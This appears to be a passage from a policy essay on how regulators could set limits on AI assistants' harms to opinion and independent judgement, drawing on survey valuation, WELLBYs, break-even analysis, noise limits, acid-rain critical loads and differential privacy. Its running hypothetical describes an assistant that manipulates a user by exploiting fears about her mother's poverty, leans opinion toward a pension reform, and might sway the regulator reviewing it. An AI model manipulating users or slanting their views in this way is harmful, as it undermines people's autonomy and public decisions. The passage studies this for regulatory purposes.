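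Defenders of surveys reply that this one was poor. The questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", and a shopper could easily read both as "not many". It also asked an open question about the maximum they would pay, a format the NOAA panel later advised against. Desvousges and colleagues excluded nearly 30% of the answers, including protests and extreme sums. They also calculated that the same gap between the largest and smallest programmes would have been statistically significant in samples more than twice as large.

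Richard Carson, who led the Alaskan survey, reviewed the wider evidence in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*. He found over 30 tests that asked separate groups to value different amounts of a good, and in most of them people offered to pay more for larger amounts. This is a good answer to the charge that the responses mean nothing, and it is better evidence than a single test, though both sides had financial backers.

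To set a limit on opinion shift at 1 point or half a point, a regulator also needs to know how much worse the larger shift is. A survey can pass Carson's kind of test without showing this, because people need only offer reliably more for the larger programme. If one group would pay $80 to prevent a 1-point shift and another would pay $88 to prevent a 10-point shift, the survey could pass. It would show that people object to distorted opinion, which the regulator presumably knew, but give almost no guidance on where to set the limit.

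*The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's manual for judging public spending, now ranks prices taken from surveys near the bottom of its methods. It warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent, and allows them only where robust evidence from behaviour is missing. The NOAA panel suggested the more modest step of asking people whether a new spill was worse than a standard one whose damage experts had already assessed, because market researchers had found people better at relative judgements than at absolute ones. A survey could compare kinds of opinion shift in the same way, but somebody would still have to price the standard case.

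### Pricing through life satisfaction

Another method uses people's ratings of their satisfaction with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of asking them about the harm. Researchers estimate statistically how much lower the ratings are among those who suffered it. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance*, published in 2021, values one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. This unit is called a wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. If a policy raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person in each year.

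The £13,000 is the midpoint of two other estimates, as HM Treasury explains in *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*. The lower one comes from the value the government already placed on a year of full health, and the upper one from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. So the figure still depends indirectly on willingness to pay. It remains in use. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury planned to update the guidance, the Chancellor announced no update, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

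The two approaches can give quite different values. For a house flooded with sewage, the WELLBY method gave about £145,000, while a survey of what customers would pay gave about £101,500. For sewage outside the house, the figures were about £16,400 and £7,200. The Treasury thinks this may be partly because the WELLBY method used floods that had happened, while the survey asked about reducing a risk.

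This method is attractive for pricing hidden influence because the victims needn't know they were influenced, but it prices only changes in their satisfaction. If fear for her pension lowered Ruth's score by 0.2 points for a year, the harm would come to £2,600. If the assistant had instead used the same tricks to soothe her with a falsehood, and raised her score by the same amount, the manipulation would count as a £2,600 benefit. The 100,000 extra supporters of the reform would probably report no change in satisfaction, so the method would price the shift in support at zero.

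HM Treasury admits that the method struggles to price small changes in risk and things that people value without using, and that it can't price a change that has never happened before. The Green Book also gives national security as an example of an effect with no credible price. A country's ability to form its own judgements seems more like national security than like flood damage to a home.

### Break-even analysis

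When a benefit has no credible price, a regulator can use break-even analysis to work out how large that benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost, and then judge whether it is plausibly that large. The Green Book recommends the same step under the name "switching value". Two American rules show how it works.

In 2012 the Department of Justice issued standards to prevent rape in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities, and estimated that full compliance would cost about $470 million a year. Its *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) priced the harm in two ways, using what people would pay to avoid such a crime and what compensation victims receive. Because it was hard to predict how many assaults the standards would prevent, the department calculated the reduction needed for the benefits to equal the cost. According to GAO, the audit office of the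 US Congress, the rule would break even if it reduced the number of victims by about 1,671 a year. The department estimated that there were more than 209,000 victims in 2008, so a reduction of less than 1% would be enough. This calculation left out benefits the department could not price.

The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, thought the exercise beside the point because Congress had never asked whether preventing rape was worth the money. Congress had told the department to set standards and limited their cost only by saying they must not impose "substantial additional costs" on prisons. The department found that the standards would add less than 1% to spending. If the answer had been 150,000 victims, the department would presumably have looked for a cheaper rule rather than conclude that prison rape was tolerable.

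In the rule on toilets, the unknown quantity was instead the value of safety, independence and freedom from humiliation. In 2010 the Justice Department required more room beside the toilet in newly built single-user toilet rooms, so that people in wheelchairs could use them without help. According to the part of the analysis that Sunstein reprints, the annual cost for rooms whose doors open outwards exceeded the benefits that the department could price by $32.6 million. People with the relevant disabilities would use these rooms about 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if the unpriced benefits were worth just under 5 cents a visit. For doors that open inwards, which need a bigger room, the gap was $19.1 million over 8.7 million visits, or about $2.20 a visit. The department judged both requirements worth their cost.

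Few people would argue with 5 cents. The $2.20 is less obvious, but a sensible person can judge whether it is reasonable, even though they can't say what dignity is worth. Break-even analysis settles a decision when the required value is absurdly low or high. In between, somebody has to judge without guidance from the method. The result also depends on the estimated number of uses. If disabled people used those rooms a tenth as often as the department assumed, the $2.20 would become $22.

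The same calculation works for the pension assistant. In the earlier example, the referendum on the reform was close enough that moving 1% of the 10 million users had a 5% chance of deciding it. Suppose that the country has 50 million adults and that each further reduction in the assistant's lean costs the developer more than the last. All the costs below are invented.

| Lean reduced | Cost | Chance of deciding the referendum falls | Required value of a vote the lean doesn't decide | Per adult |
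|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 point to 0.5 | $5 million | From 5% to 2.5% | $200 million | $4 |
| From 0.5 to 0.1 | $40 million | From 2.5% to 0.5% | $2 billion | $40 |
| From 0.1 to 0.01 | $900 million | From 0.5% to 0.05% | $200 billion | $4,000 |

The first step looks cheap, and it is worth taking if the average adult would pay $4 to keep a quirk of training from deciding the country's pension law. The last step looks too expensive and the middle one is open to argument, which narrows the choice of limit to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.1 points. That range applies only to this harm, in a referendum that somebody could model. For the slow loss of people's ability to judge for themselves, nobody has an estimate like the 5% in the third column, so the analysis can't start until someone has measured the effect.

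### Things that people refuse to price

Some philosophers think it would be a mistake to price dignity or independent judgement even if surveys worked perfectly. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equal either. Suppose someone can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. It usually doesn't, so the careers aren't equal. On this view, there is no exchange rate to discover. Raz went further about friendship, arguing that people who would sell a friend's company don't understand friendship.

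In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang drew a less drastic conclusion from similar cases. She argued that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity, although both were clearly more creative than a bad painter. Things can therefore be compared without a common unit. A regulator setting limits can hold that a large loss of independent judgement outweighs a small gain in convenience without knowing the price of either. If two options are on a par, though, further measurement will not settle the choice, and the regulator has to make it herself.

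Elizabeth Anderson objected to pricing harms by people's market choices, because what a person pays as a consumer leaves out the reasons she would offer as a citizen. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argued that people value things in different ways, and that money is a suitable measure for things they value for use. A worker who takes a dangerous job to support his family does not show by doing so that he places little value on his life. Anderson wanted people to settle such questions through public argument.

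Ordinary people seem to share some of this resistance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues (2000) told participants about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a transplant to save a young boy or save the hospital $1 million. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against a secular one. Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the money, and thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time before saving the boy. When he had to choose between two dying children, they thought better of him for deliberating longer. A regulator who publishes a price for distorted elections should expect similar condemnation, however carefully the price was estimated. That reaction is evidence about what people will accept, but it doesn't show that they are right.

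The usual reply is that any limit implies a price, even if the regulator refuses to name one. A limit of 0.5 points, for example, implies that the first step in the table was worth its cost and the second was not. Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind and that willingness to pay is a poor guide to the value of dignity, but holds that a regulator still has to assign dignity some value. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), want agencies to write down a figure even when it is little better than a guess, since a published guess can be criticized and improved.

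Experience with deaths shows why pricing a harm can be useful. Tengs and colleagues (1995) compared the costs of 500 ways of saving lives in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost. Per year of life saved, the median cost was $42,000, and some cost more than $10 billion. Nobody would have chosen that pattern on purpose, and people noticed it only because someone worked out the implied prices.

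Still, an implied price results from a decision, so it can't justify that decision. If a regulator picks 0.5 points because a committee preferred that number, an economist can calculate the value this places on a referendum. But the committee had no such value in mind, and it would not have agreed to trade at that price, for example by letting a developer buy an extra point of influence. Raz can accept that every limit implies a sum and still deny that the sum measures what people lose. The calculation is most useful as a check for inconsistency, when a regulator has set several limits and their implied prices differ a thousandfold for no reason anyone can give.

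### When each user's price misses the harm to everyone

Pricing a harm means adding up what individuals would pay for effects on themselves. Harms to a society fall partly on other people, and two experiments with social media show how far the price can be from the total harm.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Economists would usually conclude that the typical user gets about $100 a month of benefit from a free service. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group to leave for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with users who stayed, those who left knew less about the news but were a little happier and less polarized in their views on policy.

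If Facebook does polarize its users, their neighbours and fellow voters bear some of the harm, and nobody asked them to put a price on it. Whether Facebook polarizes its users is less certain than the 2018 result suggests. Allcott and a larger team repeated the exercise with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 election and found no significant effect on polarization. The price is flawed either way, because a $100 valuation would look the same whether or not Facebook polarizes its users.

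Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that prices can mislead even about users' own interests. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, they asked more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. The average user wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $47 to do the same with Instagram. But the average user would pay $28 to have all students, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 to have them all off Instagram. Many students used the apps mainly because others did and they feared missing out.

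Answers to the first question give TikTok a large positive value, answers to the second give it a negative one, and both can be honest. AI assistants could produce the same pattern. A student who would rather write her own essays may feel that she would fall behind classmates who use an assistant, and a campaign manager may feel the same about his rivals. Someone who wants to price the loss of independent judgement should therefore ask what people would pay for a change that applies to everyone. The Exxon Valdez survey did this by asking people how they would vote on a tax.

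### When the harm changes the price

Desvousges and colleagues list, among the assumptions behind survey values, that people's preferences are independent of the process that caused the damage. An oil spill meets this assumption, since oil on an Alaskan beach doesn't change how much a family in Ohio cares about seabirds, or at least not by deceiving them. Distorted opinion and lost independence violate it by their nature, because they are changes in the beliefs and preferences that a survey would record.

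Suppose researchers could find the 100,000 people whom the assistant turned into supporters of the pension reform and ask what they would pay to have their old opinion back. Most would pay nothing because, like anyone who has changed their mind, they now think the old opinion was wrong. The better the manipulation worked, the more confident they are of this, so the price measured this way falls as the harm grows.

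Pricing can even count dependence as a benefit. Suppose a man in his first week with an assistant would give it up for $50 a month. Two years later he can no longer compare two pension offers without it, and he would want $300 a month. The standard method records a sixfold rise in the benefit he gets from the product. Some of that rise may be real, because he has learned to use the assistant well, but the $300 also reflects his lost ability to manage without it. Allcott and colleagues saw a hint of this at Facebook. After four weeks away, people asked for less money to stay off than those who had never left, which suggests that part of the original $100 was habit.

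The philosopher Jon Elster discussed the general problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, so his indifference is a poor guide to what he has lost. The problem is worse when a company's product, rather than the person, changes the preference, because the company that caused the harm also lowers the price put on it.

Researchers could ask for a price from people who haven't started using an assistant. Their preferences would be uncorrupted, but they would have to imagine a loss that users themselves don't notice. People who never use assistants are an unusual group that shrinks every year, which is also a drawback of the no-AI baseline. The best option is probably to explain to affected users what the assistant did, with transcripts, and then ask them for a price. Ruth might well put a high price on what happened once she saw how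 often her mother came up. But an alarming explanation would raise the price, and a bland one would lower it.

Break-even analysis is less vulnerable to this problem because the regulator answers the question, not the people affected. How much this helps depends on the regulator's independence. An official who drafts her assessment with the help of the assistant under review could judge its influence worth less than $4 an adult for reasons that the assistant supplied.

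## Fields that set limits in units of their own

Regulators who can't put a price on a harm sometimes measure it in a unit of its own and set the limit on its cause. They have done this most thoroughly for noise from roads, railways and aircraft. The most common harm from noise is annoyance, which resembles distorted opinion in some ways. It exists only in people's heads, it is spread thinly over millions of homes, and no single vehicle is to blame. WHO Europe's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018) cites a 2011 estimate that western Europe loses the equivalent of 654,000 years of healthy life to noise annoyance each year, and 61,000 to heart disease caused by noise. The annoyance figure depends on a judgment that a year of high annoyance equals the loss of 2% of a healthy year.

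### Turning annoyance into a percentage

Noise researchers ask residents how annoyed they are. The standard question, quoted in Guski, Schreckenberg and Schuemer's evidence review for WHO, *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2017), asks people to think back over roughly the last 12 months and pick a number from 0 to 10 for how much noise from a source such as aircraft bothers, disturbs or annoys them at home. Anyone who picks 8, 9 or 10 usually counts as highly annoyed. According to Gjestland's *Measuring Community Response to Noise* (2024), the acoustician Theodore Schultz introduced this category in 1978 to count only people for whom noise was a serious problem. *The Effect of an Alternative Definition of “Percent Highly Annoyed”* recounts that Schultz also distrusted the median answer because it depends more on things other than noise.

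Engineers can calculate noise levels from traffic data. The standard European measure is the average sound level over a year outside a home's most exposed wall, with 5 decibels (dB) added to evening noise and 10 dB to night noise because people are more sensitive then. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a 10 dB increase means ten times the sound energy, and it sounds about twice as loud to most people.

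If 1,000 people live with about 60 dB of road noise and 150 of them pick 8 or more, then 15% are highly annoyed at 60 dB. Each survey gives a set of such points, and researchers fit a curve through the points from many surveys. This exposure-response curve shows how a harm grows with exposure to its cause. Schultz (1979), in *Community Annoyance with Transportation Noise*, argued that the surveys agreed well enough for a single curve to cover every kind of transport. Fidell, Barber and Schultz (1989) report that the US Air Force came to rely heavily on his curve.

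The Dutch researchers Miedema and Vos fitted a separate annoyance curve for each noise source in 1998, and the EU adopted their curves as its reference. Half of residents are highly annoyed at about 73 dB for aircraft, 78 dB for road traffic and 84 dB for trains, according to Gjestland's approximation of these curves. Miedema and Vos forced their road curve to zero at 42 dB because an ordinary quadratic curve rises again at low levels, which would mean that making a quiet street quieter annoys more people.

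### From 10% to 53 decibels

To turn curves like these into limits, the WHO panel decided on the smallest increase in each harm that mattered, read off the noise level at which that increase occurs, and set the limit at the lowest of these levels. The results for road traffic were as follows.

| Harm | Smallest increase that mattered | Road noise at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of coronary heart disease | 5% more | 59.3 dB |
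| High annoyance | 10% of residents | 53.3 dB |
| Highly disturbed sleep | 3% of residents | 45.4 dB, at night |
| Children's reading | One month's delay | Evidence too weak |

The quietest homes in the heart disease studies had noise levels of about 53 dB. The risk of heart disease rises by 8% for every 10 dB above that, so it is 5% higher at 59.3 dB. The limit was set at 53 dB because of annoyance, which no medical test can verify but which reaches its own threshold at a lower noise level than heart disease does. A separate night-time limit of 45 dB protects sleep.

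The road annoyance curve comes from 17 studies with about 34,000 participants. With L as the noise level in decibels, its equation is:

% highly annoyed = 78.9270 − 3.1162 × L + 0.0342 × L²

The reviewers' curve for road noise gives 78.93 − 166.09 + 97.16 = 10.0% highly annoyed at 53.3 dB, and the limit for roads is 53 dB. The same procedure produced limits of 54 dB for railways and 45 dB for aircraft. Aircraft noise has the strictest limit because the reviewers' curve for aircraft gives about 23% highly annoyed at 53 dB.

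The 10% was a judgement. WHO Europe explains that the panel first considered 5% for highly disturbed sleep and 10% for annoyance, then decided these limits left too many people affected. It lowered the sleep figure to 3% but kept 10% for annoyance, which it regarded as less serious. For heart disease, it considered 1% and settled on 5% only at the end, after a long discussion.

The limit is sensitive to this choice because the road curve is almost flat at low noise levels, where it already gives 9% highly annoyed at 40 dB. If the panel had chosen 8%, the limit would have been about 47 dB, and at 12% it would have been about 56 dB. The equation also predicts more annoyance as noise falls below about 46 dB, a fault that Miedema and Vos had corrected in theirs.

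WHO's 53 dB marks a level above which the panel was confident that harm increases. It is not a tolerable risk level as HSE uses the term, because the panel left costs and feasibility to governments. A government might reasonably settle on a higher figure after working out the cost of making its roads quieter.

### The dispute over aircraft

The limit for aircraft drew the most criticism. Truls Gjestland, an acoustician at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, objected to the choice of surveys. In *A Systematic Review of the Basis for WHO’s New Recommendation* (2018), he collected 18 surveys conducted since 2000 that in his view met the reviewers' own criteria. The reviewers had used only six of them. In his set, 10% of residents were highly annoyed at 53.4 dB instead of 45 dB, a difference of more than six times in sound energy.

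Half of WHO's 12 aircraft noise surveys came from a study of high blood pressure that recruited only people aged 45 to 70, and older research suggests that annoyance peaks at about 45. The study's researchers left Athens and Milan out of their pooled results because annoyance there was so high. The Athens airport had opened only two years before the survey. Gjestland (2019) added in *Reply to Guski, Schreckenberg, Schuemer, Brink and Stansfeld* that a campaign group at Heathrow had urged its members to take part.

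The reviewers disagreed in *Comment on Gjestland, T. A Systematic Review* (Guski, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2019). They pointed to newer studies that found little or no effect of age, and said they had included every study that met their criteria because they did not want to exclude any on speculation about bias. Gjestland had also complained that Amsterdam's airport supplied 40% of the respondents. When the reviewers recalculated the curve without weighting the surveys by size, it hardly changed below 50 dB. This answers the complaint about Amsterdam, but it doesn't explain why another reasonable selection of surveys moved the limit by 8 dB.

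Local history is probably a large part of the explanation. Where an airport has just opened a runway, or where people are arguing about its expansion, residents report the same annoyance at 6 to 9 dB less noise than people elsewhere. By the reviewers' own count, 63% of the respondents in WHO's set lived near such airports. Gjestland put the share at about 83%, compared with about 10% in the surveys that Miedema and Vos used. These residents' annoyance is real, but a regulator setting a limit for ordinary airports needs a sample with a typical share of such airports, and WHO's sample probably had too many.

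Noise level explains only about a third of the variation in individual answers, a figure that both sides accept. The rest is partly due to how sensitive people are to noise and what they think of its source. *On the Temporal Stability of People's Annoyance with Road Traffic Noise* (Gjestland, 2020) reports that the level at which 10% of residents are highly annoyed has ranged from about 45 to 75 dB in surveys of road traffic. Regulators still use average curves because they can forecast the traffic on a new road but not the attitudes of its future neighbours. Gjestland calls attitudes "essentially useless for regulatory purposes" for this reason.

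### Has annoyance changed over time?

In 2015 and 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent questionnaires to 40,000 households near 20 airports, and more than 10,000 replied. The *Neighborhood Environmental Survey* listed aircraft noise among 13 possible nuisances so that people would not realize it was about airports. At 65 dB, between 60.1% and 70.9% of people were highly annoyed. The 1992 figure, based on Schultz's curve, was 12.3%, according to *FAA Releases Long Awaited Study on Noise Annoyance* (2021), a summary by the law firm Kaplan Kirsch. Americans appeared to have become far less tolerant of aircraft.

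Gjestland attributes most of this change to the way researchers asked. In the FAA's survey, half of the residents were highly annoyed at 60.2 dB, 13 dB below the level on Miedema and Vos's curve. But the FAA surveyed people by mail, while the older surveys used telephone calls and visits, and people report more annoyance on paper than to a live interviewer, a difference equivalent to about 5 dB. The FAA also counted the top two points on a five-point scale as highly annoyed, which covers 40% of the scale instead of the 28% used in the older surveys. Scoring the answers the older way raises the FAA's figure by another 5 dB. Together with 0.3 dB for traffic volume, these corrections bring it to 70.5 dB, within 3 dB of the older figure.

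The correction for scoring is convincing because it uses the same people's answers. The correction for post and telephone is weaker because it relies on about 2,000 of the original respondents who volunteered for the telephone survey, and the FAA warns that it is less robust. That correction also does not show which method is more accurate, since people may exaggerate on paper or be polite on the telephone.

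Guski and colleagues still think that annoyance has risen, even near airports without abrupt changes. The evidence on roads supports Gjestland, who found no trend in 61 surveys from 1969 to 2014. *How Does a Community Respond to Changes in Aircraft Noise?* reports that residents of Ho Chi Minh City were considerably less annoyed by aircraft in 2019 than in 2008, although there were 3.3 times as many flights.

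The FAA is reviewing whether to keep 65 dB as its threshold for significant noise, according to its *Noise Policy Review*. It kept that limit when it updated its guidance on environmental reviews, although the measured harm had risen fivefold. AAAE, an association of airport executives, says in *DOT and FAA Provide Opportunity for Comments on Updated NEPA Implementation Guidance* that the update made no meaningful changes to how the agency evaluates noise.

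### Critical loads for acid rain

Sulphur and nitrogen from power stations and vehicles fall as acid on lakes and forests, often hundreds of miles away. In the 1980s European scientists began to set limits by estimating each place's critical load, the largest amount of pollution that, as far as anyone knows, does no significant harm to a chosen sensitive part of the environment. It is measured in acid equivalents per hectare per year, a unit for how much acid arrives, whatever its source.

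Scientists set limits on acid pollution by working backwards from its effect on a living thing. In 1986 Norwegian researchers surveyed about 1,000 lakes and compared the state of the fish with the water's capacity to neutralize acid. In lakes with a capacity of at least 20 microequivalents per litre, brown trout had about a 95% chance of being unharmed. If minerals from the surrounding rock naturally give a lake a capacity of 60, acid can use up 40 microequivalents in every litre before the lake falls to that level. If 1,000 litres of water a year run off each square metre of land around the lake, the limit is 40,000 microequivalents per square metre per year. This equals 400 equivalents per hectare, roughly the acid from 6.4 kilograms of sulphur.

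European governments used maps of critical loads to negotiate a 1994 sulphur treaty. Since no affordable plan could bring every lake and forest below its critical load, they aimed to close about 60% of the gap between the acid then falling and the load that would protect 95% of the sensitive area. In the terms of risk regulation, the 60% target set the tolerable level, and the critical load was closer to an acceptable one.

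The method is weaker for forests than for lakes. Scientists commonly set the forest limit at the point where soil water contains as many nutrient ions, such as calcium, as aluminium ions, based partly on experiments with seedlings. A 1995 review by Cronan and Grigal estimated that trees face about a 50% risk of damage when calcium and aluminium are equal. The trout limit allows a risk of about 5%, so two limits with the same name and unit give different levels of protection. The standard calculation gives the load that a place could bear indefinitely, but leaves out how long damage or recovery takes. A lake can remain without trout for decades after acid deposition falls below its critical load.

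### Limits of acceptable change in wilderness

Managers of American wilderness areas used to try to work out how many visitors each area could hold. But the number of visitors predicted damage poorly, because the first few nights of camping in a year kill much of the vegetation on a site and further nights do little more damage. In 1985 the US Forest Service researchers Stankey, Cole and colleagues proposed limiting the change in an area's condition rather than the number of visitors, in a method they called "limits of acceptable change".

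Managers and the public first agree on what matters about an area and divide it into zones, from the most remote to the busiest. They choose indicators, such as the area of bare ground at a campsite or the number of other groups a visitor meets in a day. After measuring present conditions, they set a standard for each indicator in each zone. They monitor the indicators and must act when one breaches its standard, for example by moving a campsite or rationing permits.

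The Forest Service first applied the method at full scale in the Bob Marshall Wilderness in Montana, where a task force of hikers, horse riders, commercial guides, environmentalists and scientists worked on the plan for about five years. The plan called for visitors to have an 80% chance of meeting no other groups on the trail in a day in the most remote zone, and no more than five in the busiest. The task force chose these limits because its members could accept them, and no experiment could have determined them.

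The method has trouble accounting for people who leave. Hikers who hate crowds stop coming when an area gets busy, and the newcomers never knew it when it was quiet. A survey of current visitors may therefore find everyone satisfied even after years of decline. If managers revise the standards to match, the limit loosens as conditions worsen. Cole and Stankey later stressed that the method works only when two goals conflict and people agree that one of them may be compromised only to a limited extent. In Montana the conflict was between access and solitude, and everyone on the task force wanted some of each.

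### Differential privacy

Statistics about a group can reveal things about its members. If a company publishes its average salary before and after one person joins, anyone who knows how many people work there can calculate the newcomer's pay. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proposed differential privacy, which limits such leaks by adding random noise to published results. The parameter epsilon (ε) sets how much any result may depend on one person.

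Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's record, and let M be the procedure that publishes a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under ε-differential privacy, no published result can be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. With ε = 0, the results can't depend on anyone's data and are useless. A larger ε allows more accuracy but protects privacy less.

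An old survey method shows how this works. A researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each privately tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again, and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A tax evader answers yes three quarters of the time and an honest taxpayer a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The researcher would expect 250 yeses if nobody had evaded tax and 750 if everybody had, so if 400 people answer yes, she can estimate that 30% evaded tax.

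Suppose Tom's neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that Tom evaded tax. If the neighbour sees Tom's yes, he should raise his estimate to 25%. If Tom answers again with new coins and says yes a second time, the estimate should rise to 50%. The epsilons of separate releases add up, here to about 2.2, so an organisation can set a limit on the total and divide it among its releases.

The mathematics doesn't determine how large the budget should be. Dwork wrote in 2008 that choosing ε is "essentially a social question", and that she and her colleagues tended to think of values such as 0.01, 0.1 or ln 3. Apple has used an ε of 4 a day to learn which emoji people type. The largest public test was the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had found that it could reconstruct individual records from the tables it published in 2010 and, by matching those records to commercial data, correctly identify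 about 17% of the population. Some demographers replied that many of the reconstructed records were no better than guesses.

The Bureau decided to add noise to its 2020 census counts. Redistricting officials, tribal governments and other users complained that early test versions, some with an ε of 4.5, were too inaccurate for small places. In 2021 the Bureau released redistricting data with an ε of 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and the rest for housing. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal guarantee allowed some result to be 28 million times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. This is a bound on the worst case, and because the Bureau spread the ε over many tables, the actual leak about most people was surely far smaller. The Bureau arrived at 17.14 by asking how accurate the data had to be, and nobody could have derived that number from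 a principle about privacy.

Differential privacy also limits only what a person's own record reveals. If a release shows that nearly everyone in a village votes the same way, it reveals something even about a villager whose record was not included. The village bears this loss as a group, and no choice of ε limits it.

### What opinion and autonomy would need

In all these cases, people could measure the cause of the harm, knew roughly how the harm responded to it, and had a benchmark that enough people accepted. None met all three conditions perfectly. The response to noise varies a great deal, and there is no accepted value of ε. Opinion and epistemic autonomy meet the conditions less well, to different degrees.

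An AI developer can measure exposure better than an airport can, because its logs record how often each user asked about pensions and how many tasks a student handed over. But unlike a noise level of 60 dB, which means the same outside every house, the same message can affect people very differently. Ruth, in the earlier example, was susceptible to reminders of her mother's poverty that would not have moved other users. To measure how far an answer is slanted, someone must also decide what a neutral answer would be, which raises the problem of the undistorted baseline again.

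Measuring the link between exposure and harm is a bigger obstacle. The noise survey depends on annoyed people knowing that they are annoyed. If an assistant's users had to rate from 0 to 10 how much it had distorted their views in the last 12 months, Ruth would probably answer 0, and the result would mainly measure how suspicious people are of AI. Researchers would have to compare users with non-users, or run experiments on persuasion, to get data points for a curve relating exposure to harm. The curve could soon be out of date, because a developer may replace its model within months and the new one may persuade people differently. Aircraft fleets change over decades, which leaves time to repeat the surveys. Autonomy is a little easier to measure, since researchers can give people the same reasoning test every year without the assistant's help.

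Differential privacy limits a system's output rather than what people do with it, which suggests a way to set a limit without a response curve. A developer could promise that no information the assistant has about a user's fears will make any kind of answer about pension policy more than three times as likely. To check this, testers would ask the same question many times, with and without the conversations about Ruth's mother in the assistant's memory, and count how often each kind of answer appears. Ruth's assistant would fail, since it would hardly ever mention a mother's poverty to a user who had never brought it up. The assistant that leans towards the pension reform would pass, because it leans the same way with everyone. The rule would also restrict some helpful answers, such as reassurance for a user who says she is frightened.

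An accepted benchmark is hardest to find for shifts in opinion. People argued about whether 10% highly annoyed was too many, but nobody wanted more annoyance, whereas the reform's supporters would welcome 100,000 more people joining them. A benchmark for manipulation is more realistic because hardly anyone defends being manipulated. A panel could discuss what percentage of conversations being manipulative is too high, much as WHO's panel did for annoyance.

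For autonomy, the wilderness method looks more promising than the others. Teachers, parents and students could agree, for instance, that at least 80% of students leaving a school should be able to write a reasoned argument without an assistant, and that the school must change its rules when fewer can. Like the hikers in Montana, they want some of both goods, here the convenience of an assistant and the skill of writing without one. They would need to set down the standard soon, while enough of them still remember writing without an assistant.

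## Severity scales for harms to rights and democracy

Nobody has a unit for the loss of a free press or of the right to vote, as they do for noise or acid rain. People who want to limit such harms can still describe several levels of severity in words and judge which level a given case fits. These ordered levels form a severity scale, which can be used to rank harms of different kinds. Using the scale demands less than monetization because people only have to say which of two harms is worse, without naming a price.

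### Scale, scope and irremediability

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a company judges the severity of a harm to human rights by its scale, its scope and how hard it is to remedy. The principles aren't legally binding on companies, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that year, and many governments and businesses support them.

The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, defines scale as how grave a harm is and scope as how many people it affects or will affect. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can return the victims to a situation at least as good as before. Compensation counts as a remedy only if it can do that. An employer can pay back withheld wages, but if an internet company gives its users' data to a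 government that uses it to jail dissidents, no payment can give them back their years in prison.

Any one of these features is enough to make a harm severe, so a harm that is slight for each person can be severe because it reaches so many. Older thinking about risk tended to discount such harms. The assistant that leans towards the pension reform has little effect on any one user, but it changed 100,000 people's minds. The developer could correct the lean, but nobody could find those people or rerun the referendum. Ruth was harmed more than any one of them, but she is one person, and showing her the transcripts might undo most of the harm.

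The guide gives no figures, so two companies could disagree about whether 100,000 people is a lot. It also defines harm as reducing an individual's ability to enjoy a human right, so someone has to name the right. The obvious candidate here is the right to hold opinions without interference, in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. People can dispute whether an accidental lean counts as interference, just as they dispute whether it counts as manipulation.

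Severity is used differently here than in HSE's limits. In ordinary risk assessment, a low probability can make up for a severe outcome. The UN guide treats severity as the main factor and uses probability mostly to decide which problems a company should deal with first. It also rejects any equivalent of a carbon offset, so a company can't excuse harm to rights in one place by doing good in another. A tolerable risk level, by contrast, permits some harm for the sake of a benefit. A company can use the UN test to rank harms and decide how much effort each deserves, but the test doesn't set a tolerable level of harm.

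### The MIT survey

The largest attempt to put numbers on such judgements for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from biased decisions to autonomous weapons.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity keeps prominent experts from swaying the others, and repeating the questions lets people who misread a definition correct their answers. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts could see charts of everyone's ratings, the written comments, and AI-generated summaries of those comments. One expert changed their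 scores for competition between AI developers after others suggested in the comments that cutting corners on safety could lead to many of the worst outcomes.

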